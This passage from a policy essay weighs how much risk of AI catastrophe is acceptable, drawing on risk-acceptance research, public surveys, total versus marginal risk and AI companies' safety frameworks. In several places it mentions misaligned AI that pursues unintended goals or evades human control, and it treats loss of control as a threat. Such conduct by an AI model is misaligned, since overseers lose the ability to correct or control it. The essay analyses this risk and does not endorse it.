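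The benefits and the risks also depend on the same abilities. Jones points out that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is the kind most likely to threaten humanity's existence. A developer who counts on superintelligence to cure ageing therefore can't consistently dismiss the danger on the grounds that superintelligence is speculative. The FDA's decision on interleukin-2 was simpler because trials had measured how many patients the drug helped and how many it killed.

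## Consent, and what risk the public says it would accept

The cancer patients who took interleukin-2 could have refused it, and so could the heart patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison, but nobody has asked the eight billion people whom superintelligence might kill or cure for their consent. The second half of premise 4 is that no one's consent justifies a laxer limit for AI than for other industries.

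### Chosen and imposed risks

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, made the best-known attempt to measure how much more risk people accept when they choose it. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he argued that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and harms by trial and error. If so, accident records show which risks people have come to accept. For each activity, he compared deaths per person per hour of exposure with the yearly benefit per person, and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria*, this result became central to later risk criteria.

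Starr's ratio of 1,000 between acceptable voluntary and involuntary risks is fragile. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with his data. His line for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. Starr thought acceptable risk rose with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous. When Otway and Cohen fitted a line to the other three points, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, so the same activity could be 64 times as dangerous. The new line also crossed the one for voluntary risks, which meant that the ratio varied with the benefit and eventually reversed. Otway and Cohen agreed that choice and personal control seem to matter, but called any numerical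 ratio speculative.

Accident records can also mislead because people avoid what they fear. The Adam Smith Institute's *Risky Business* notes that British traffic kills about a third as many children as it did in 1922, when there was hardly any traffic. Deaths fell because parents thought the streets so dangerous that they stopped letting their children out. A low death rate can therefore mean that people have refused a risk, whereas Starr's method assumes they have accepted it.

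Britain's HSE makes a much smaller allowance for choice than Starr does, since its risk ceiling for workers is only ten times its ceiling for the public. The nuclear and chemical limits already protect people who never chose the risk, so it would be a mistake to apply Starr's factor to them to get a stricter limit for AI.

### Dread, novelty and scale

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. They had members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judge 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013 (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

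In both studies, participants rated the risk or the benefit of each activity, then said how much safer it would have to become, or how much riskier it could be, to reach an acceptable level. They also scored it on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills many people at once. Two factors explained most of the variation in these scores: "dread", for risks that seem catastrophic, deadly and frightening at a gut level, and "unknown risk", for those that are new, delayed or poorly understood. In the 2013 data, dread influenced how risky an activity seemed more than it had in the earlier study, and it was more closely tied to whether people had chosen the risk and could control it.

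Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic in *Rating the Risks*, an early study by the same researchers. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, although the Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. Experts' risk ratings closely followed the number of deaths in an average year and showed no relationship to the nine characteristics.

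An AI system that could cause human extinction would presumably score much as nuclear power did, because it would be new, poorly understood, hard to control and able to kill everyone at once. People would probably see it as very risky, but it's less clear how strict a limit they would want. In 1978 people most wanted to make safer the activities they saw as riskiest, but Fox-Glassman and Weber later found no significant link between perceived risk and the desire for more safety. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items, yet considered their current risk roughly acceptable. They wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer, and cars five to eight times safer.

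Only some of the things that make a risk frightening are good reasons to regulate it more strictly. The number of people who could die is clearly a good reason, and so is the fact that others impose the risk. Novelty matters mainly because people are unsure how large a new risk is, so it becomes a weaker reason as evidence accumulates.

### When it is acceptable to impose a risk

Consent could matter morally even if surveys showed that people were indifferent to it. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something else overrides it. Anyone who endangers others then has to justify it to each of them. Hansson rejects the method used in Bostrom's simplest model, which weights each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so a favourable total isn't enough to justify the risk.

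Strictly requiring consent from every person exposed to a risk would make ordinary life impossible. A surgeon can get the patient's agreement, but drivers can't get it from the thousands of strangers their exhaust reaches. If every one of those strangers had to agree, a single refusal would end all driving, and the same goes for power stations and most factories.

Hansson therefore allows a person's right not to be exposed to risk to be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Car exhaust roughly fits this description where most people who breathe it also benefit from road transport. Someone without a car who lives beside a motorway has a stronger complaint. Regulators partly address such complaints by protecting the people most exposed, as the EPA did when it set a benchmark for benzene's cancer risk before considering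 costs.

The lack of individual consent doesn't by itself make AI development wrong. A developer could argue that AI meets Hansson's condition, since everyone shares the risk of extinction and might live longer. But Bostrom and Jones both found that people's interests differ even when they face the same odds, so the gamble could be good for people on average and still be bad for hundreds of millions.

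AI also lacks most of the safeguards that make it fair to impose air pollution on people. People who breathe polluted air can vote for tighter limits or sue the polluter, and governments can respond as evidence of harm accumulates. A company that launched a superintelligent system would be deciding for people in countries with no authority over the company, and nobody could correct or compensate for extinction.

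Approval by an elected government would partly answer the objection, just as a planning decision can authorise a power station that some neighbours oppose. But that government could not consent on behalf of people in other countries. A broad international agreement would come much closer to collective consent, and premise 4 would then be hard to defend on this ground, even if many individuals still objected.

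Supporters of rapid development can reply that people who will die without AI haven't consented to a delay either. The right Hansson describes doesn't directly support that reply, because a cautious developer doesn't expose anyone to ageing. But a law against building superintelligence would take away a chance that some people want, so it also needs a justification.

### The Australian survey

Without a vote, surveys come closest to showing what people would agree to. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, led a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. His *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) reports that 94 percent expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He says AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as aviation, and 30,000 times as risky according to AI experts.

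Noetel's multiples seem to compare total deaths per year, not the odds of dying on a flight. He doesn't show the calculation, but his other figures are consistent with this. He puts the risk of flying at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, which implies 4.5 billion passenger journeys. Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day. That matches his comparison of AI to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day, if each carries roughly 330 people.

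Noetel cites forecasts of a 2 to 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Combining these with the 2022 tournament's extinction forecasts (0.38 percent from superforecasters and 3 percent from AI experts) nearly reproduces his multiples. The table assumes that catastrophes short of extinction kill a tenth of the world's eight billion people.

| Step | Lower forecast | Higher forecast |
|---|---|---|
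| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| Part of that chance that is extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Average deaths by 2100 | 43 million | 312 million |
| Average deaths per year over 75 years | 580,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths | About 3,900 | About 28,000 |

Noetel may have used a different method, but his figures are at least arithmetically plausible. They are harder to interpret, because the gap depends on how much people fly. If people flew twice as much, aviation would cause about 300 deaths a year and the gap would halve, even though neither flying nor AI had become safer or more dangerous. The risk to one person is a better comparison. Someone who takes four flights a year has about a 1 in 7.5 million chance of dying on one of them. On the forecasts in the table, that person's yearly risk from AI would be about 540 to 3,900 times as high.

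Six hundred thousand deaths a year among eight billion people is a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,000 per person. That is slightly below HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000, so Britain might tolerate a factory that was "4,000 times riskier than flying", provided that its operator kept reducing the risk. The higher multiple implies a risk of about 1 in 1,800, more than five times the ceiling. The image of crashing Dreamliners is also misleading in one respect, because it compares a count of people who have died with an average over possible futures, in most of which no such catastrophe happens.

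The 94 percent figure is weak evidence of the odds people would accept. Noetel paraphrases the question instead of quoting it, and "AI systems" could mean anything from chatbots to superintelligence. Respondents probably didn't have 1 in 30 million in mind, and many may have taken "as safe as flying" to mean "very safe". In an American poll, AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025), about six in ten people called plane travel safe, and about the same share called car travel safe. Yet according to the Manhattan Institute, Americans in the mid-1980s were 70 times as likely to die on a car journey as on the same route by scheduled airline.

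The survey's trade-off questions are more informative because they included numbers. Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Much of the public would therefore accept far less risk than Bostrom's simplest model allows, in which 20 extra years of life would justify up to a 33 percent risk of everyone dying.

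The other half did not rule out a 1 percent risk, even though it is far higher than aviation's. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44 percent of them wanted AI to be as safe as flying but did not rule out a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Either they had no number in mind for aviation or the promised benefits changed their answer. The second explanation would count against premise 4, because it would mean many people do consider benefits a reason to accept more risk.

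Another survey also found this worry. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that 65 percent of Australians polled by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, held that view, up from 52 percent in 2024.

### American voters and mandatory standards

American voters also want binding rules, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It recruited them from online panels that people choose to join and reported a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Most questions made respondents choose between two policies:

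| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% | 13% |

The standards would require companies to guard against extreme risks, including AI that helps make biological weapons or evades human control. Eighty-two percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans preferred standards to no regulation.

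In a separate question, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This is close to the principle that the operator has to prove its technology safe. The ban in the table set a similar condition, since it would last only until research proved more powerful systems safe, but just 21 percent chose it over mandatory standards. The two proposals differ in scope, because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. The question format probably matters too, because people readily agree with a cautious statement when nobody offers them an alternative. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that poll results on AI depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask.

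The poll is good evidence that voters don't want companies to decide alone how much risk to take. It doesn't show what probability of catastrophe voters would accept, because the published results include no question about that. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, calls for a structured public debate to set acceptable failure rates. It points out that society has no agreed rate for AI in work such as emergency response or urgent medical triage. The aviation regulators who arrived at one in a billion didn't consult the public, so a limit for AI set through such a debate would have a better claim to public consent than aviation's limit has.

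### Roads and nuclear weapons

Regulators' limits are only one sign of the risk a society tolerates, and it lives with some risks far above them. When HSE set its ceiling for the risk from a factory at 1 in 10,000 a year, British roads posed the same risk to the average person.

Nuclear weapons may be worse. Nobody knows the yearly chance of a nuclear war, but if it were 1 in 1,000 and the war killed a tenth of humanity, each person's yearly risk of dying in one would again be about 1 in 10,000. There has been no such war since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, but that doesn't rule out a much higher chance. Even if it were 1 in 100 a year, a risk no regulator would accept from a reactor, the world would have had about a 46 percent chance of getting through those 77 years without a nuclear war.

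In *Risk Within Reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) call society's way of managing risk "deeply flawed". They think society overreacts to unlikely but vivid dangers, and to frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, while neglecting the risks from cars and diet. Someone who agrees could argue that the strict limits are mistaken and that AI shouldn't have to meet them. In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) had already doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk.

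Some of the inconsistency is only apparent. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Bayer questions whether a special aversion to disasters is mismanagement. Drivers have some control over their risk and get an immediate benefit from taking it. Road accidents also kill a few people at a time, so governments can learn from them and improve cars and roads. These differences don't justify all of the inconsistency, since pedestrians and child passengers have little choice. But Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that people want cars to be several times safer, which suggests that they tolerate the present death rate without considering it acceptable.

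Nuclear arsenals are a harder case because they endanger people who never agreed to them, across borders and on a huge scale, much as AI might. Governments may have judged deterrence worth the danger, in which case society does sometimes accept an imposed risk of catastrophe. Or each nuclear state may fear disarming while its rivals stay armed, so the weapons remain even if everyone would prefer a world without them. Anthropic's staff gave Coxon a similar reason for racing to build superintelligence. When a risk persists because nobody can safely stop first, its persistence is poor evidence that people accept it.

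Existing arsenals also don't justify creating new dangers of the same size. One badly run chemical plant gives a city no reason to approve a second, and some reason to be stricter, because its residents already face more risk than they should.

The objection seriously weakens any version of premise 2 that gives "society" a single limit. The premise is easier to defend as a claim about what regulators require when an identifiable operator imposes a risk on the public. Even then, a critic can fairly ask why the test for AI should be one in a million when people live with a risk of 1 in 10,000 on the roads.

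If the risk people accept on the roads is the standard, the limit is a hundred times higher, about the same as the British ceiling. The tournament superforecasters' estimate is within that ceiling, but Hubinger's is above it. No peacetime activity that governments license for the general public carries a risk close to the one he describes.

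## How much of the risk belongs to one developer

Hubinger's 10 percent estimate covers every AI system that anyone might build over ten years, whereas a reactor's risk limit applies to a single plant. An AI company can therefore object that it should be responsible only for its own share of the risk. It may also argue that the world is safer with the company than without it. Both objections challenge premise 5, which holds that a developer is responsible for the risk it helps create.

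### Total, own and marginal risk

Total risk is the chance that AI from any source causes a catastrophe. A company's own risk is the chance that its systems cause one. Its marginal risk is the total risk with the company minus the total risk without it.

Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 20 percent with a company and 21 percent without it. The company's marginal risk is minus one percentage point, so it makes the world slightly safer. But the total risk is still 20 percent, and some of it may come from the company's own systems. If those systems account for 5 points and rivals' systems for the other 15, closing the company would remove its 5 points but raise the rivals' risk from 15 to 21.

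Nuclear regulators limit each plant's own risk, meaning how often that particular plant would have an accident. If we apply the same test to AI and assume that five equally dangerous companies share Hubinger's 10 percent, each would have an own risk of 2 percent over ten years. That is about 0.2 percent a year, or 20 times Britain's ceiling of 1 in 10,000. A company would have to account for no more than about a hundredth of the total risk to get below the ceiling, and no more than about a ten-thousandth to reach the broadly acceptable level. There are so few frontier developers that the average share is nowhere near that small.

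It isn't always clear which developer's risk a catastrophe should count towards. *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* recounts that Amodei, while at OpenAI, developed the idea of scaling laws, which predict that language models will improve with more data and computing power. The idea helped lead to ChatGPT. If another company used it to build a dangerous system, the harm would count towards that company's risk, even though the idea came from elsewhere.

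Marginal risk captures this kind of influence but has a worse defect as a test of responsibility. If each of five companies were certain to build a system that kills everyone, closing any one of them would change nothing, because the other four would still do it. Each company's marginal risk would be zero, and all five could truthfully say they made no difference.

### Amodei's defence

In the June 2026 Bloomberg interview, Emily Chang asked Amodei whether something Anthropic built could cause civilisation to collapse. He said "I certainly hope not", then turned from the risk Anthropic itself creates to the total risk from all developers. He blamed the total partly on the number of companies, with "new ones created if the void isn't filled". He also said half of what Anthropic does is try to reduce the risk.

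Amodei's argument that Anthropic lowers the risk more than it raises it is a claim about marginal risk. The summary published with *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* lists the main figures from the interview, but none of them measures how much Anthropic raises or lowers the risk.

His claim depends on three assumptions: that rivals would go ahead without Anthropic, that its presence does little to speed up the race, and that its safety work spreads to other companies. In the worked example, suppose that Anthropic closed and rivals took over its business, adding 4 percentage points to their 15 percent risk. Losing its safety ideas would add 3 points, and weaker competition would slow rivals down and subtract 1, for a total of 21 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time to show how much the result depends on each.

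| Change to the example | Total risk without the company | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | −1 point |
| Rivals don't take over its business | 17% | +3 points |
| Its presence speeds up the race more, adding 3 points instead of 1 | 19% | +1 point |
| Its safety ideas don't spread | 18% | +2 points |

With these invented numbers, the company slightly reduces the total risk, but it would increase it if any one assumption were wrong. A company with more influence, whose safety ideas kept rivals' risk 10 points lower instead of 3, would still reduce the total even if both of the other assumptions were wrong.

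Nobody can measure a developer's marginal risk directly, because that would require knowing the total risk in a hypothetical world without that developer. Informed people's estimates of the total differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so a difference of one percentage point would be too small to detect. The best available evidence concerns the assumptions behind estimates of marginal risk.

### Would rivals build it anyway?

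Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else, according to the newsletter The Deep View. Downes (2026) quotes the newsletter's remark in a commentary on Amodei's essay that has the same title.

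Even some people who want a pause accept part of this. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he says the US lead over China is much shorter than that.

By contrast, Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Rivals have also shown more interest in slowing down than the defence implies. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. But a company gives up little by endorsing a slower pace until it has to delay a model, and according to the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals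 found rare agreement on safety* (2026), putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

If each company continues mainly because it expects the others to, then "they would build it anyway" can justify refusing to stop alone, but not refusing to stop jointly, because it is false of the companies as a group. Amodei supports a joint slowdown but not a halt. Lifland quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he says authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

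The assumption also leaves out timing. Without Anthropic, rivals might still build the same systems, but several years later. In Bostrom's models, a delay that long can greatly reduce the risk if safety research continues.

### Does Anthropic speed up the race?

The evidence on speed is the least favourable to Amodei. Karpf points out that Anthropic is "currently winning that AI race" and beating OpenAI. Amodei told Chang that Anthropic was "very far ahead" on model quality and that Mythos, the model it withheld from general release, had "incredibly accelerated" the company's research and the production of its next models. A leading company that moves this fast gives competitors a reason to hurry, although nobody knows how fast they would have moved without it.

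Anthropic has also done some things that slow development. Amodei said releasing Mythos would have sped up research elsewhere too. Withholding it therefore held back rivals, though it probably also widened Anthropic's lead, since the company kept using the model itself.

In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. These measures show that Anthropic is willing to give up some speed, but they are small compared with the years of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary.

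Amodei answers that a company can be more cautious when it leads. He told Chang that it is very hard to withhold a model like Mythos "if you're not the leading player". If he is right, a company has to race to reach a position where it can slow down. Any danger it creates on the way counts against it, and the strategy reduces the total risk only if the later caution removes more risk than the earlier speed added.

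### Does its safety work spread?

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and copy one another's good practices. His example is interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. He says that Google DeepMind began such research after Anthropic did, and that some rivals copy Anthropic "while they're attacking us".

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reports that some other companies have followed Anthropic in adopting classifiers, filters that detect and block help with making biological weapons. But not every company has done so, and nothing requires those that have to keep them. Classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, so a competitor could save money by removing its own. Amodei calls this a potential prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by cutting a safeguard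 even though all would be better off if everyone kept it. He says no single company can solve it voluntarily.

This admission deserves more weight than his account of the race to the top, because it weakens the case for his company's influence. Carelessness can also spread, since several companies' policies let them relax their safeguards when a competitor's are weaker.

Laws are a more reliable way to spread good practice. Anthropic helped craft California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to be more open about their safety practices. These laws apply to rivals whether or not they want to follow Anthropic's example. However, the laws mostly require disclosure, which is not enough to make a dangerous model safe.

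The classifiers also address misuse of existing kinds of models, while Hubinger's 10 percent estimate is mainly about losing control of superintelligence. Anthropic's research may help others solve that problem, but according to Hubinger the company doesn't have a solution yet.

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon rejected the defence when he resigned. He argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, and that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

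Amodei's claim could still be true. The assumption about rivals is plausible for a company acting alone, and some of Anthropic's safety work has spread. But Anthropic's effect on the speed of the race could easily outweigh the benefits, and the company has not shown otherwise.

### How regulators treat the same plea

A company can't get a reactor licence by arguing that a careless rival would otherwise build a worse plant, because the regulator can reject the rival's application too. Governments have no comparable licensing system for frontier AI, so the argument is stronger for AI than for nuclear power.

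Amodei wants governments to take on more of that role. In June 2026 he wrote that early policy measures were at least a year behind AI's progress, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he wanted independent auditors to have an effective veto. If auditors could block any American company's model, none of those companies could argue that an American rival would release something worse, though they could still argue that a developer in China would.

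Regulators sometimes consider alternatives. One aim of the NRC's 1986 safety policy is that nuclear plants pose no greater risk to society than competing ways of generating electricity. But this goal is in addition to the requirement for adequate protection, which a plant must meet even if it is safer than a coal plant.

Tobacco regulation goes further. Under a 2009 US law, the FDA considers whether a new product would lead smokers to quit and whether it would attract people who don't use tobacco. In January 2025, it authorised 20 ZYN nicotine pouches, partly because a study had found that many users of cigarettes and other tobacco products switched completely to the pouches. The agency had found that allowing the pouches on the market was better for public health than keeping them off it, but stressed that this did not mean they were safe.

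An AI company could ask for similar treatment, but it would need evidence that its models replace more dangerous ones instead of adding to them. Amodei's comparison with an airline ten times safer than its competitors illustrates the difference. Suppose the existing airlines have 100 crashes a year. If the new airline takes over half their passengers, the total falls to 55. If it attracts the same number of new passengers and the others keep all of theirs, the total rises to 105. Passengers can also protect themselves by choosing the safer airline, but someone who used only the safest company's AI could still die in a catastrophe that another company caused.

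### Responsibility and the better choice

Philosophers disagree about whether "someone worse would do it" is a good excuse. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more eagerly. Anyone who judges actions only by their results should tell him to accept. Williams thought that reasoning overlooked the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do.

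On the first view, a company with a negative marginal risk does nothing wrong by continuing, unless it could reduce the total further by doing something else. On the second view, it is still responsible for its own risk, which is 5 percentage points in the worked example. Premise 5 is much easier to defend on the second view. Licensing systems come closer to that view because they test each plant or aircraft design separately.

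Amodei doesn't rely entirely on marginal risk either. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. If only marginal risk mattered, that belief would not be enough reason to stop, because a careful company might still do less harm than whoever replaced it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends heavily on developers' choices, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But if developers' choices matter this much, a company can't attribute the danger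 only to the technology and the number of competitors.

A company can therefore be the better choice and still fail an absolute standard. In the worked example, a regulator with authority over only that company would raise the total risk from 20 to 21 percent by closing it. A regulator with authority over every developer would have no reason to accept either figure, and could require all of them to stop until they showed that their systems were safe enough.

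## What companies and governments have set as limits

A regulator needs a limit to decide whether an AI system is safe enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that none had stated a limit that combined a probability with a severity of harm. A few had said how much harm would be unacceptable, but not how unlikely it had to be.

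The companies mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. Outsiders can sometimes check whether a company has added the safeguards it promised for a threshold, but not how much risk remains afterward.

### Risk limits and capability thresholds

A company that wants to stop its model from helping terrorists make a biological weapon could set a risk limit or a capability threshold. Under a risk limit, it might refuse to release any model that raised the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000. Under a capability threshold, it might add safeguards once the model could guide a science graduate through making the weapon. The company can test for that capability by giving the model relevant tasks. To estimate the risk, it would also have to consider how many people want to carry out such an attack, whether they can get the model, and how well prepared the authorities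 are.

Koessler and colleagues say that risk limits are more principled but capability thresholds are easier to apply. A risk limit directly addresses the harm the public cares about, and it can use the same units for different dangers. Without one, a company might unknowingly tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. The company can still choose its safeguards, so it has a reason to look for better or cheaper ones.

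The main argument against risk limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and no one group has all the relevant knowledge, since companies know how people use their models while governments know more about terrorists. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring the material and releasing it, which would make it harder for any one person to manipulate the overall estimate.

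Agreeing on the number would be hard too. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, limits range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year across industries and countries.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first set a risk limit, then work out which abilities would push the risk above it, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds when making decisions. NRC staff similarly worked back from health goals to a benchmark for large radioactive releases. Most AI companies set capability thresholds without first setting a risk limit. They asked whether an ability could lead to a disaster, but not how likely the disaster was, so nobody can tell whether their thresholds are too strict or too lax.

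Methods for estimating the risk have improved since 2024, at least for cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a technique in which researchers divide an attack into steps, estimate how much AI would help with each, and combine the results. Researchers have applied it to nine types of cyberattack. Loss of control over AI is much harder to model because there is no historical data.

### What companies promised

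At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate precautions. The agreement let them define these thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors, and most chose capability. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time of Stelling and colleagues' study, but some that had promised one, including the French company Mistral, had not.

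Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's framework as of July 2026. The table compares it with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues describe them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for stronger safeguards | Abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research | "High" or "Critical" abilities in several areas | "Critical Capability Levels" |
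| Harm the framework aims to prevent | Existential threats or similar global harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe harm", not defined |
| Highest acceptable probability of that harm | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can rivals' behaviour affect the decision? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a designated safety officer, sometimes with the board and a separate trust | Company leadership, though the board can reverse a decision | An "appropriate governance function" |

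Some frameworks contain precise numbers, but these measure how fast AI is improving, not how likely it is to kill people. One of OpenAI's thresholds is AI improving five times as fast as it did in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. Anthropic has a threshold for AI doubling the rate of progress. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling as an example too, but the 2025 revision of its framework refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress.

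Google DeepMind also declined to set explicit criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and called its thresholds in that area exploratory. Misalignment is the danger behind Evan Hubinger's 10 percent estimate.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model crossed the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, a test related to marginal risk. If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could say that its own was not unique.

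European transport regulators also use a relative test, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. This test works reasonably well for railways because people have long experience of existing trains and broadly accept their risk, but nobody has established that the risk from rival AI models is acceptable.

### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, came closer to an absolute standard. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. The policy gave no probability for "acceptable", but the promise to pause didn't depend on what other companies did.

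Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their most capable models will not cause a catastrophe, but says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

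In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, unlike Google DeepMind and xAI, which weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most advanced AI in two situations. Both concern models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that are dramatically speeding up AI progress:

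- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic's staff gave Coxon as their reason for hurrying. The first promise also lapses when a competitor catches up, even if Anthropic's model is as dangerous as before. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to it.

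The rewrite did add disclosure requirements, which would make it harder for Anthropic to hide a high risk but would not stop it from accepting one. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models and explain whether their benefits justify those risks. It must say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger rivals already pose. If this added, or marginal, risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

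### "Low" risk and a 10 percent chance of extinction

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had found errors in its training, monitoring and security, and said the same standard of work would be inadequate for more capable models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. When it later released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said those incidents had made it less certain about the risk.

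Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent weeks after the August report. The two statements can both be true because the report covers one company's existing models, while Hubinger's estimate is mainly about future systems from any developer.

Both could be true if most of the risk came in the later years. Ten years contain 20 six-month reporting periods. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 in each of the first 16 periods and 2.6 percent in each of the last four, the total would be about 10 percent. A company responsible for all of that risk could truthfully publish reassuring reports for the first eight years.

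If Hubinger is right, honest reports on the most advanced systems will at some point have to rate the risk much higher than "low", and they would have to do so before the danger arrives. What a company does at that point matters most. Anthropic's current policy would let it continue if it could justify doing so by comparison with its rivals.

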